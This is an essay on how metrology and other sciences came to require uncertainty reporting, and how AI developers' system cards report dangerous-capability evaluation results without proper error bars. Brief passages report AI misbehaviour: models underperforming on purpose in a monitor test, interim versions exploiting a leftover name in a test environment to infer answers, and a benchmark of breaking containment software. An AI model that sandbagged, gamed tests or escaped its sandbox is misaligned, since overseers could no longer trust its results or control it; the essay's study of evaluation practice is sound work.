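# How scientific fields came to require uncertainty reporting, and the lessons for AI safety evaluations

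## What an error bar claims and what dangerous-capability tests measure

Uncertainty reporting means publishing a measured value with a statement of how far the true value may lie from it. In metrology, the science of measurement, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), by a joint committee of international standards bodies, treats a measurement result as a value plus its uncertainty, meaning the doubt that remains after measuring. Error reporting was once optional in metrology, particle physics and clinical trials, and each field came to expect it by a different route.

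Companies that build the most capable AI models now run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as helping to make a weapon or attacking a computer network. They publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, and use them to decide which safeguards the model needs. The results often appear as a single percentage without an error bar.

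### One score and its interval

Suppose a model attempts 40 hacking tasks and solves 12. The point estimate, the single best value from the measurement, is 12/40, or 30%. The evaluator uses these 40 tasks to estimate what share of a much larger set of similar tasks the model would solve. A different 40 tasks might have produced 9 successes, or 15.

The standard error puts a size on that luck. It is the typical distance between the point estimate and the true value that arises from sampling alone. For a score p on n independent tasks, the simplest formula is

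SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.30 × 0.70/40) ≈ 0.072

or about 7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, here from 16% to 44%. That is wide. A model that solves one task in six and a model that solves more than two in five are both compatible with the same 12 successes. With 400 tasks and the same 30% score the interval would run from 25.5% to 34.5%, so ten times the work buys roughly a threefold gain in precision. The formula also breaks down at the extremes: for a model that solves 0 of 40 tasks it gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd.

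The "95%" describes the method used to compute the interval. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times, with fresh tasks and a new interval each time, about 95 in 100 intervals from a sound method would contain the true value. Statisticians call that share the method's coverage. Coverage should match the stated level, so it is poor if intervals labeled 95% contain the true value only 80% of the time.

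The true rate is a fixed number that the interval from 16% to 44% either contains or does not, so the interval does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate lies in that range. A probability for the rate itself requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief. Nor does the interval mean that 95% of future scores will fall inside it. Such errors are common enough that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to them, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The guide also covers misreadings of the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some stated hypothesis (say, that two models are equally capable) were true. A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found the misreadings widespread even among people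 with advanced statistical training.

Ian Arawjo, who studies AI evaluation at the Université de Montréal, accepts the distinction in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) but calls it "largely irrelevant for practical decision-making", because the two kinds of interval usually converge when datasets are large. He is probably right about large datasets. A more dangerous misreading is to assume that the interval covers every way the test could be wrong.

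### What the interval leaves out

Someone who steps on a bathroom scale five times may see 70.2, 69.8, 70.1, 69.9 and 70.0 kilograms. Averaging more weighings reduces the error from this scatter. But if nobody zeroed the scale and it reads 2 kilograms heavy, the average of a thousand weighings will be very precise and still 2 kilograms too high.

The scatter corresponds to sampling error, which comes from using a limited number of questions, runs or people. The bad zero is a systematic error, which shifts every result in the same direction and does not shrink with more data. A confidence interval calculated from the readings accounts only for the scatter.

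One source of systematic error in AI tests is weak elicitation, meaning that the prompting, tools, training and computing budget fail to bring out the model's best performance. Scores then come out too low, and doubling the number of questions only narrows the interval around the wrong value. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do with better prompting, further training or longer runs. JCGM warns metrologists against leaving any meaningful source of error out of the calculation, partly because the omission can lead to wrong decisions when someone compares the result with a limit.

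### Three bars for one result

Charts usually show uncertainty as an error bar, a line that extends to either side of the point estimate. Readers can't interpret its length unless a label says what the bar represents. For the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks, a bar of one standard error runs from 23% to 37%, and a 95% interval runs from 16% to 44%. If the evaluator ran the same 40 tasks five times and counted between 11 and 13 successes, a bar showing the range across runs would go from 27.5% to 32.5%. All three bars are correct, but the narrowest shows only how much the model's score varies when it repeats these 40 tasks, not how it would do on another 40.

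An error bar of one standard error is a confidence interval with a low confidence level. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, a guide for pharmacologists, puts that level at 68% for large samples and 58% for a sample of three. Arawjo argues that readers still treat the interval as nearly certain, so developers who plot standard errors halve the visible uncertainty. In the recent charts of AI results he looked at, most error bars showed standard errors and most lacked a clear label.

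Error bars can also mislead readers who are comparing two models. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs*, a psychology paper, gives the rule of thumb that two independent averages with similar standard errors must be about three standard errors apart for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. But bars that extend one standard error either side of each average stop overlapping when the averages are only two standard errors apart. A reader can therefore see a gap between two models' bars even when the difference is not significant.

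Readers do not reliably ask what kind of error bar a graph shows. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, 27% of students mentioned standard deviations when explaining error bars, 6% mentioned standard errors and 2% mentioned confidence intervals. One first-year student correctly wrote that the information in the exercise's error bars was unclear because they had no label.

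### What developers test for

AI developers' safety frameworks focus mainly on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (the automation of AI research). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks these three areas and defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers all three of OpenAI's areas and adds nuclear and radiological threats and harmful manipulation.

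Within each area, the developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to novices with basic technical training in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic similarly separates its CB-1 threshold, for known weapons, from CB-2, for novel ones.

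These thresholds describe events in the world, and no one can ethically stage them. Developers measure stand-ins, of four main kinds.

Question sets are the cheapest dangerous-capability tests to run. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 322 virology troubleshooting questions, each with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. Ho and Berg (2025) surveyed the field for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

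In agent tasks, the model uses tools inside a computer environment, often over many steps. ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark, supplies 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, and awards points for progress toward running arbitrary code. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these older flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 recent ones (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With only 20 flaws, the result on one can change the score by up to 5 percentage points if each counts equally.

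In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and grade what they get. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports experts' ratings of the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Averaging the ratings would hide this disagreement, which is itself evidence about uncertainty.

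A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. This kind of test comes closest to measuring what the thresholds are about, and it costs the most. Its standard error depends largely on the number of participants, which is usually far smaller than the number of questions in a question set. The details can also be hard for outsiders to follow. Ho and Berg looked at Anthropic's trial of bioweapons planning for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and the company's risk threshold was a fivefold improvement. That would seem to require a score of 125%, and the published description did not give the range of the scale.

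### From a score to a decision

Developers make decisions by comparing test results with thresholds, and they use judgment at several points. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for individual tests, often the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile, and then weighs the tests together. Google sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, with a safety buffer so that a warning comes before the model reaches that level. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

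A rule-out claim is a conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability or falls below a capability threshold. Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of its listed levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. Failing to rule out a capability also has consequences. In August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. Three and a half weeks later, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. The August announcement contained no score or interval.

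A developer can express doubt about a rule-out in words instead of numbers. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below its CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Readers can tell from this that Anthropic was less confident, but not how much less confident or how close the model was to the threshold.

When a test is used to show that a model falls below a danger threshold, the upper end of the interval matters most. Suppose experts agree that a model able to solve 40% of the hacking tasks needs stronger safeguards. The model that solved 12 of 40 scored 30%, but its interval reaches 44%. The test has therefore not ruled out that the model is over the threshold. The same 30% on 400 tasks would have an upper end of 34.5% and would support the claim that the model is below the threshold, as far as sampling error goes. Looking only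 at the point estimate also gives developers little reason to run a larger test, because a small, noisy one is no harder to pass.

Astra's result on ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures, shows how fine the margin can be. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 45.37%, counting refusals as correct answers, against an indicative threshold of 54%. Applying the simple formula to those figures gives a 95% interval from 36% to just under 55%, which includes the threshold. But an evaluator who wants only an upper bound, the highest value that the data do not exclude at a stated confidence level, can use 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96 for the same 95% confidence. That bound is 53%, below the threshold. Because the verdict can depend on such a choice, other fields decide beforehand how to count uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit. The 54% threshold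 is also uncertain, since it comes from the scores of 19 scientists. The choice of bound did not affect the outcome in this case, since Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on the other three tests in the group and OpenAI treated the model as High.

Error bars can be useful even though these tests are only loosely connected to real weapons. Ho and Berg think a high score on a biology benchmark is highly ambiguous, because real laboratories are messier than questions about them, but that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk. If they are right, the tests are most informative when a low score is used to argue that a model adds little risk, and that is when it matters most to report the upper end of the error bar accurately.

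Two things would have to change before such results routinely carried honest intervals. First, companies would need a shared method, so that their error bars count the same sources of error and are compared with the threshold under a rule fixed before anyone sees the score. Arawjo's proposal of labeled 95% intervals is a start on the easiest part of that. Second, someone would need the power to require the intervals. The developer usually chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, runs most of the evaluations and writes the system card, and Ho and Berg point out that it has a reason to test too little or to understate capability, since a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate, with standards bodies and auditors voluntarily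 doing some of that work in the meantime.

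## What current system cards report and leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a flagship model with a long system card in the first days of September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Anthropic has since announced version 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The newer card keeps much the same layout, judging by the section headings in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

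In its executive summary, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's net accuracy score on factual questions is "slightly below Mythos 5 (within error bars)". In the same summary, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and says it holds "this judgment with some uncertainty". It does not quantify that uncertainty there.

A judgment that pools expert ratings, a tabletop exercise and several automated tests has no obvious standard error, but the individual results do. The body of the card reports uncertainty better than the summary does. Anthropic labels 95% confidence intervals on two of its biology tests and on an index of general capability.

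OpenAI also reports uncertainty for some results and not others. It describes a drop in Astra's score on hateful image prompts as "not statistically significant", and it labels 95% intervals on its jailbreak results. For a test of whether monitors notice Astra underperforming on purpose, the caption gives the number of questions (400), the number of samples per question (three), and the type of error bar (95% Wilson intervals, which work better than the simple formula near 0% and 100%). The written discussion of Astra's biological, cyber and AI-research capabilities includes nothing comparable. The charts may show more, but OpenAI compares scores with thresholds in the text, where it uses only point estimates.

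### The results side by side

The table covers the main kinds of dangerous-capability result in the two cards. The developer's written risk conclusion does not use an interval in any of these cases.

| Test | Items and runs | People | Interval in text or caption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: long virology tasks | 2 tasks, runs not stated | None | None | 0.81 and 0.87, against a line of 0.80 |
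| Anthropic: virology questions | Described in earlier cards | Expert average as baseline | Bootstrap 95% | 0.58, against 0.221 |
| Anthropic: evading DNA screening | 10 pathogens, 5 criteria | None | Bootstrap 95% | 1 of 10 pathogens, against 10 of 10 |
| Anthropic: RNA design | 8 attempts | 57 human participants | Individual runs and range | Above the 75th human percentile |
| Anthropic: expert red-teaming | Ratings of scenarios | At least 3 chemists, plus biologists | Individual ratings | No rating of 4 out of 4 |
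| OpenAI: four tests for High biology | 322, 108, 60 and 156 questions | 36, 19 and 12 experts on three of the tests | None | Three above threshold, one below |
| OpenAI: four tests for Critical biology | 1,100 held-out sequences in the largest | 14 experts surveyed on three thresholds | None | All four short of threshold |
| Anthropic: Firefox exploits | 50 crash categories, 5 trials each | None | Counts only | 245 of 250 |
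| OpenAI: Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges | None | Counts only | 10 of 22 |
| Anthropic: capability index | n = 46 | None | 95%, method stated | 161.98 |
| OpenAI: research debugging | 41 bugs | None | None | 78.05%, below a threshold the text does not state |

In biology, Anthropic reports labeled intervals for the tests where they matter least. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert baseline on the virology questions, so no plausible interval would change the verdict. The company plans to drop the DNA screening test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work biologically. The biology score closest to its threshold is the 0.81 on a long virology task, and neither the text nor the caption gives an interval for it. Showing at 95% confidence that the true score is above the 0.80 threshold would require a standard error of about 0.006 or less.

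This omission does little harm. Anthropic already treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, and applies the matching safeguards, so a score on the wrong side of the threshold would not loosen them.

Some lower-stakes results also have unlabeled error bars. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of clearly harmful requests, but does not specify in the table's caption whether the ± is a standard error or a 95% interval. If it is a standard error, the 95% interval is about twice as wide as a reader might assume.

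### Biology scores and the problem of refusals

For the tests behind its High threshold in biology, OpenAI reports the number of questions, the source of each threshold, and two scores per test. Astra refuses many of these questions because OpenAI trained it to, so the second score counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI calls this score a conservative upper bound, but it accounts for what refusals could hide and not for sampling error.

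Counting refusals as correct can decide whether a model's score crosses a threshold. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, which people learn at the bench and rarely write down. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16, so it scored 63.33%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The threshold is 80%. The 95% Wilson interval around the raw score runs from 51% to 74%, entirely below the threshold, while the interval around the adjusted score runs from just under 80% to 95%, almost entirely above it. If a developer published only one of these intervals, it would seem to have settled whether the model reaches the threshold, but the answer would depend on which interval it chose. OpenAI was right to publish both scores and act on the higher one.

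The virology questions have the same problem across organizations. OpenAI reports 55.78% for Astra, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the questions, tested a pre-release version and got 57.8%, but it excludes refused questions. SecureBio's convention would give about 60% on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's two scores differ by more than seven points, while sampling error on 322 questions is about five points either way.

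The number of runs is harder to find. OpenAI's description of ProtocolQA, the 108-question set about faulty laboratory procedures, doesn't state it. Astra's score of 41.36% would be 44.67 questions out of 108, which is impossible in a single run without partial credit. Three runs with 134 correct answers out of 324 would produce that score. Readers should not have to infer the number of runs, since it affects the interval. Three passes over 108 questions provide much less information than 324 different questions.

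The thresholds also come from small samples. On TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about errors in unpublished protocols, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts, which was 36.4%. All 12 experts would score below the true 80th percentile about 7% of the time (0.8 to the twelfth power), so even the best of their scores is not a safe upper limit for it. Astra scored 48.44% before any adjustment, so the threshold's uncertainty probably didn't affect the result.

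### Ruling out the most dangerous biology

In biology, OpenAI claims to have ruled out that Astra reaches Critical, the higher of the company's two thresholds. OpenAI gave Astra four prediction tasks built mostly on unpublished laboratory data, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all four.

Astra's nearest miss was in predicting which variants of a viral shell would package successfully. Its predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the measured one, below the threshold of 0.600. A standard approximation for a rank correlation on 1,100 sequences gives a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.57. The whole interval is below the threshold, so the data support the rule-out when the only uncertainty considered is from the choice of sequences. Reporting this interval would have strengthened OpenAI's case.

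There is more doubt about the thresholds themselves. OpenAI calls the 0.600 threshold preliminary. For the other three tasks, it writes that setting a threshold "is difficult" and that it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The text does not report how much the experts' answers varied. Readers would want to know if half of them would have set the threshold at Astra's level, and publishing the spread would be easy.

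A test that OpenAI is retiring shows that a narrow confidence interval can be of little use. Astra had to find the one protein in five that binds to a target, in a dataset spanning 492 binding sites. It scored 0.0%, while its weaker predecessor had scored 7.6%. If each site supplied one question, the upper bound on Astra's success rate would be below 1%. But OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had used a name left in the test environment to work out how many true binders to expect, which is part of the reason it is retiring the test. OpenAI disclosed all of this.

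Anthropic relied much more on people to rule out CB-2. Mythos 5.1 passed the company's "notable capability" benchmarks on both automated tests for novel weapons. It scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on RNA design and, using only domain knowledge, predicted viral shells better than a specialized protein model. Anthropic treats such tests as necessary but insufficient, so it did not count passing them as crossing the threshold.

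The reporting on these tests is mostly good. Anthropic ran eight attempts per model and plotted individual runs, so readers can see how much the scores vary. Oddly, the main charts for RNA design leave out runs that scored below the human median. A separate panel shows the full range, but readers who look only at the main charts will see less variation than Anthropic found.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 mainly because expert red-teamers found it weak at original ideas and at strategy. Anthropic adds that no expert has yet given any model a 4 on its scale, the level of a world-leading specialist. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of experts. If 63% of a large pool of experts would give a model a 4, there would still be a 5% chance that none of three experts drawn at random from the pool would do so. Real panels are not random draws, and Anthropic's experts also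 gave reasons, which carry information that a rating doesn't. But ratings alone from three people are weak grounds for ruling out that a model has reached that level, and outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 determination also worried about very small expert panels.

The tabletop exercise had a similar weakness. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The biologist was a plant pathologist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. If the microbiologists did as well as the plant pathologists, that would suggest the model can substitute for scarce expertise, which is the capability CB-2 covers. Anthropic reports that graders "could not reliably distinguish" the two groups' work, although the plant pathologists' teams did slightly better.

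With only five teams, no ranking could have reached the usual 5% significance level. There are ten ways to choose which two of five teams finish on top, so even if the specialists had taken first and second place, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten. The exercise therefore could not distinguish a large specialist advantage from none, but it was still useful for what the participants noticed, such as a tradeoff between resistance genes that the specialists caught and the model did not flag.

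Anthropic does take its uncertainty into account. It red-teamed an earlier version of the model with the safety training removed, and writes that its confidence is modestly lower because it suspects this version was somewhat weaker than the final one. It also applied stricter biology safeguards to Mythos 5.1 than CB-1 requires, which is a sensible way to handle unmeasured uncertainty.

### Cyber results come with counts

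Both companies report cyber tests more fully than biology tests, probably because a computer can check whether an exploit worked. The cards include many raw counts, and readers can calculate an interval from a count and a total. OpenAI reports that Astra beat 10 of 22 targets on Sandbox Bench, which tests whether a model can break software like that used to contain it, while Astra's predecessor beat one. The 95% Wilson intervals, 27% to 65% and 1% to 22%, do not overlap, so the improvement is clear even on such a small test.

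Counts also let readers check how a system card describes its results. In a test of finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Claude Opus 5 on 4. Anthropic calls this "a step up" from both earlier models. The gap to Opus 5 is too large to put down to luck, but the gap to Mythos 5 could be luck. Even if Mythos 5.1 succeeded on all 13 of the older model's targets and four more, the two models would differ on only four targets. If they were equally capable, all four would favor the same model one time in eight, just as four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

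OpenAI does something similar when it summarizes SecureBio's results. It describes Astra's 0.728 on a test of evading DNA screening as "a new high" because the previous model scored 0.726, but it calls scores of 65.9% and 66.5% on another test "broadly comparable". Without intervals, the writer decides whether a small difference counts as an improvement. Both companies are sometimes more careful. For one safeguard comparison that slightly favored its new model, Anthropic notes in a caption that the difference is "likely within noise".

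The number of runs can change a cyber score as well as its precision. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser-engine flaws. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running code of its choice, and Astra scored 100%. Anthropic reports averages per attempt, along with the number of runs in which Mythos 5.1 ran code of its choice, which was 222 of 410, or 54%. Most of the gap between 100% and 54% could come from the scoring. A model with a 54% chance on every flaw would succeed at least once in five attempts about 98% of the time. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so Mythos 5.1 might not reach 98% under OpenAI's rule.

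Large item counts can mislead too. SRE-Bench tests how well models analyze compiled software using 262 programs derived from only 19 originals. A model that understands one original will probably do well on all its variants, so the 262 results are less informative than results from 262 unrelated programs would be.

None of this undermines OpenAI's main cyber conclusion, that Astra reaches its Critical threshold. In supervised trials, Astra found unknown flaws and built working attacks against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without expert guidance. One verified success is enough to show that a model can do something, and an interval adds little. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the card describes two, so OpenAI is extrapolating somewhat, but in the cautious direction.

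Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, partly because it had "yet to see novel offensive capability", while acknowledging that the model was getting closer to the upper tier. The strength of that evidence depends on how long and how hard people looked. The system card gives many counts for the benchmarks, most of which start from known flaws, but no total for the search that would have found novel attacks.

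### AI research and the missing threshold

OpenAI concludes that Astra does not reach High in AI self-improvement. One piece of evidence is a test of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), which OpenAI describes as below its indicative threshold, but the text does not state the threshold. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 63% to 88%, so if the threshold were 85%, for example, the test would not have ruled out that Astra is above it. Omitting the threshold matters more here than omitting the interval, which readers can calculate themselves.

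Anthropic's system card includes a threshold for CoBench, an internal test in which a model diagnoses past engineering problems at the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the test in more detail. In the system card, Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 slightly below Opus 5 and above Mythos 5 in the text, but gives the scores only in a chart, which makes them harder to find.

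The best-documented interval in either card is for Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. According to the caption, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Outsiders can criticize Anthropic's method because the company described it. Random subsets that each contain 80% of the data overlap heavily, so their results vary too little. For a plain average, the variance across such subsets is (1 − 0.8)/0.8, or one quarter, of the true sampling variance, which makes the interval half as wide as it should be. The index is more complicated than an average, and Anthropic may correct for this. If it doesn't, the published interval is probably too narrow.

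The interval also has no visible effect on the conclusion. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "lands slightly above" Opus 5, which has an index of 160.73, even though the two models' intervals overlap almost completely. When old values shift after a data update, the company reassures readers that the shifts are "well within our reported error bars", but the same bars would cover the difference between the two models. The question that matters for risk is whether progress is speeding up, which depends on the slope of the trend across models, and the card gives no interval for that slope.

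Anthropic bases its conclusion mainly on the daily experience of its staff, who had used Mythos 5.1 extensively and did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. METR, an outside evaluator, tested the model for ten business days and reached a similar view, which it expressed in phrases such as "we currently suspect". Evidence of this kind may well be better than any benchmark, but outsiders cannot check it or compare it from one model to the next.

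### A reporting standard that already exists

Developers could close many of these gaps by following STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. It lists what a model report should include about chemical and biological benchmarks so that outsiders can judge the results. Criterion 4(ii) covers the uncertainty of scores, and another criterion covers falsification conditions, the results that would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion.

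*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed. None of the three reports met seven of the criteria. On virology tests, Google DeepMind gave labeled intervals and the other two companies did not. Anthropic now labels its virology intervals as well.

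The falsification criterion is harder to meet and may be the more important of the two, because an interval helps readers only if they know what the result has to stay below. Anthropic comes close to meeting it on AI research, where it names a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, caused by AI, as a sign that a model has crossed the threshold. However, it redacts many of the measurements that would show whether this has happened. On novel weapons, Mythos 5.1 passed the automated benchmarks but stayed below the threshold, and readers can't tell what pattern of expert ratings would have put it above. OpenAI has numerical thresholds for each biology test but doesn't explain what it would have concluded if Astra had crossed only one of the four Critical thresholds.

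In one case outside the weapons and cyber tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper tier for harmful manipulation. The company classed this result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are fair objections, and more evaluations need an "inconclusive" category. But a developer should decide before the test what counts as inconclusive, and should apply the label just as readily to reassuring results.

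Google DeepMind publishes a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers weapons information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations and for the approach behind its content-safety evaluations. Anthropic also relies on earlier cards to describe its virology tests. Developers can describe a method once and refer back to it, but each new card has to include the uncertainty interval and the number of runs because these change with every model.

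The habit of leaving out uncertainty is much older than these cards. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Many people who run dangerous-capability evaluations come from this research culture, so they may omit intervals more out of habit than to hide something.

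### Would publishing more be dangerous?

Developers have good reason to keep some details private. Publishing a list of questions about making a virus that a model answered correctly could help someone make one, and public test questions may end up in the training data of future models.

Very little of this applies to an interval. Someone who reads that a model scored 45%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 55%, can work out that the test had about 100 questions, but not what the questions were. OpenAI already reports results while withholding sensitive details. It does not name the software in Sandbox Bench, because nearly all the flaws were previously unknown, but it reports that Astra broke four of five runtimes, five of fourteen file parsers and one of three network proxies. It also does not name the browser that Astra attacked, but it reports that the first success took 29 hours.

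Some omissions are more defensible. Anthropic redacts its internal measures of research speed, which would interest competitors. In such cases, STREAM lets a third party attest to details that the developer withholds. METR already sees some non-public information about Anthropic's models, but it said its work on Mythos 5.1 was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. A useful attestation would need a narrower brief, with the evaluator confirming the number of items and runs, checking how the company calculated the interval, and stating whether the threshold was fixed before the test.

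## How metrology agreed on one way to state uncertainty

An outside evaluator can check how a company calculated an interval only if people agree on the correct way to calculate it. Metrology had no such agreement until the 1980s. Its laboratories had published error bars for generations, but they calculated them in different ways, and the error bars were often much too small.

### Error bars that missed

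In "Enduring Values", a 1968 address published in 1972, the statistician W. J. Youden listed 15 measurements of the astronomical unit, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, each with the experimenter's own range of possible values. Stigler (1996) reprints the list in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*. Every value after the first falls outside the range stated just before it. For example, Newcomb's range in 1895 was 93.20 to 93.35 million miles, and six years later Hinks got 92.83 million. Later ranges were much narrower but no more reliable. In 1958 the team at Millstone Hill put the distance between 92.873 and 92.875 million miles, a stated error of 1,000 miles, but missed the modern value of about 92.956 million by about 80,000. Only two of the 15 ranges contain the modern value.

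Measurements of the speed of light had the same problem. Cherry notes in *Measurement Error*, a University of Waterloo teaching sheet on Youden's address, that 24 results spanned 3.5 kilometers per second, while half the claimed errors were well under 0.5.

Part of the reason, as Youden (1961) pointed out in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, is that physicists often estimated their error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series reveals only the scatter. Researchers in Ottawa, for example, measured the acceleration due to gravity by timing a falling rule, with 32 drops for each of two equally carefully calibrated rules. The averages, 980.6139 and 980.6124 cm/s², differed by about eight standard errors, far too much to be explained by the scatter between drops. With only one rule, the team would have had no sign of a problem. Youden complained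 that each laboratory changed almost nothing in its own setup, while moving to a new laboratory changed everything at once, so nobody could tell which part of the equipment caused the disagreement.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) looked at the pattern across many constants. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, for example, turned out 15 years later to be off by three of his standard deviations because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In another case, six early measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well with each other, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

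One measure of overconfidence in stated errors is how often a new result lands more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. This should happen about 2% of the time if the stated errors are right and follow a normal distribution. In *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report that it happens between about 10% and 40% of the time for physical measurements. They also describe a distribution that fits past measurements better than the normal one. Under this distribution, a later value lies more than two stated standard deviations from the earlier one about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in twenty under the normal distribution.

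Stigler suggests that the people who set standards also had a motive to play down their doubts. Adrien-Marie Legendre invented the method of least squares while working on the length of the meter, and he published it without any way to assess its accuracy. His job was to deliver a single length for the meter, and Stigler imagines Napoleon's reaction to hearing that the length lay somewhere between those of two bars. A company has a similar motive when it announces that its model falls below a danger threshold.

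### From a questionnaire to a guide

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, asked its bureau, the BIPM, to work with national laboratories on a common way to express uncertainty. Ernest Ambler, a committee member and director of the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), initiated the request.

The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all of them wanted an international procedure, but they did not agree on what it should be, according to JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the lightly corrected edition of the guide that eventually came out of this work. In 1980 the BIPM brought together experts from 11 of the laboratories, who settled on a short text called Recommendation INC-1. It has five points:

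1. Laboratories should sort the components of uncertainty by how they evaluated them, statistically (category A) or by other means (category B), and list every component with its method.
2. They should express category A components as variances, which are squared standard deviations, and state how much data lies behind each.
3. They should express category B components as approximate variances and treat them in the same way.
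4. They should combine all the components by the usual rule for variances.
5. If they multiply the total by some factor to get a wider range, they should always state the factor.

The committee cautiously adopted the recommendation in 1981, describing the proposals as a possible basis for "an eventual agreement" (text reproduced in Collé and Karp, 1987, *Measurement Uncertainties*). It told the BIPM to try out the proposals in international comparisons and invited other organizations to test them and comment. In 1986 it asked all participants in its own comparisons to report their uncertainty this way.

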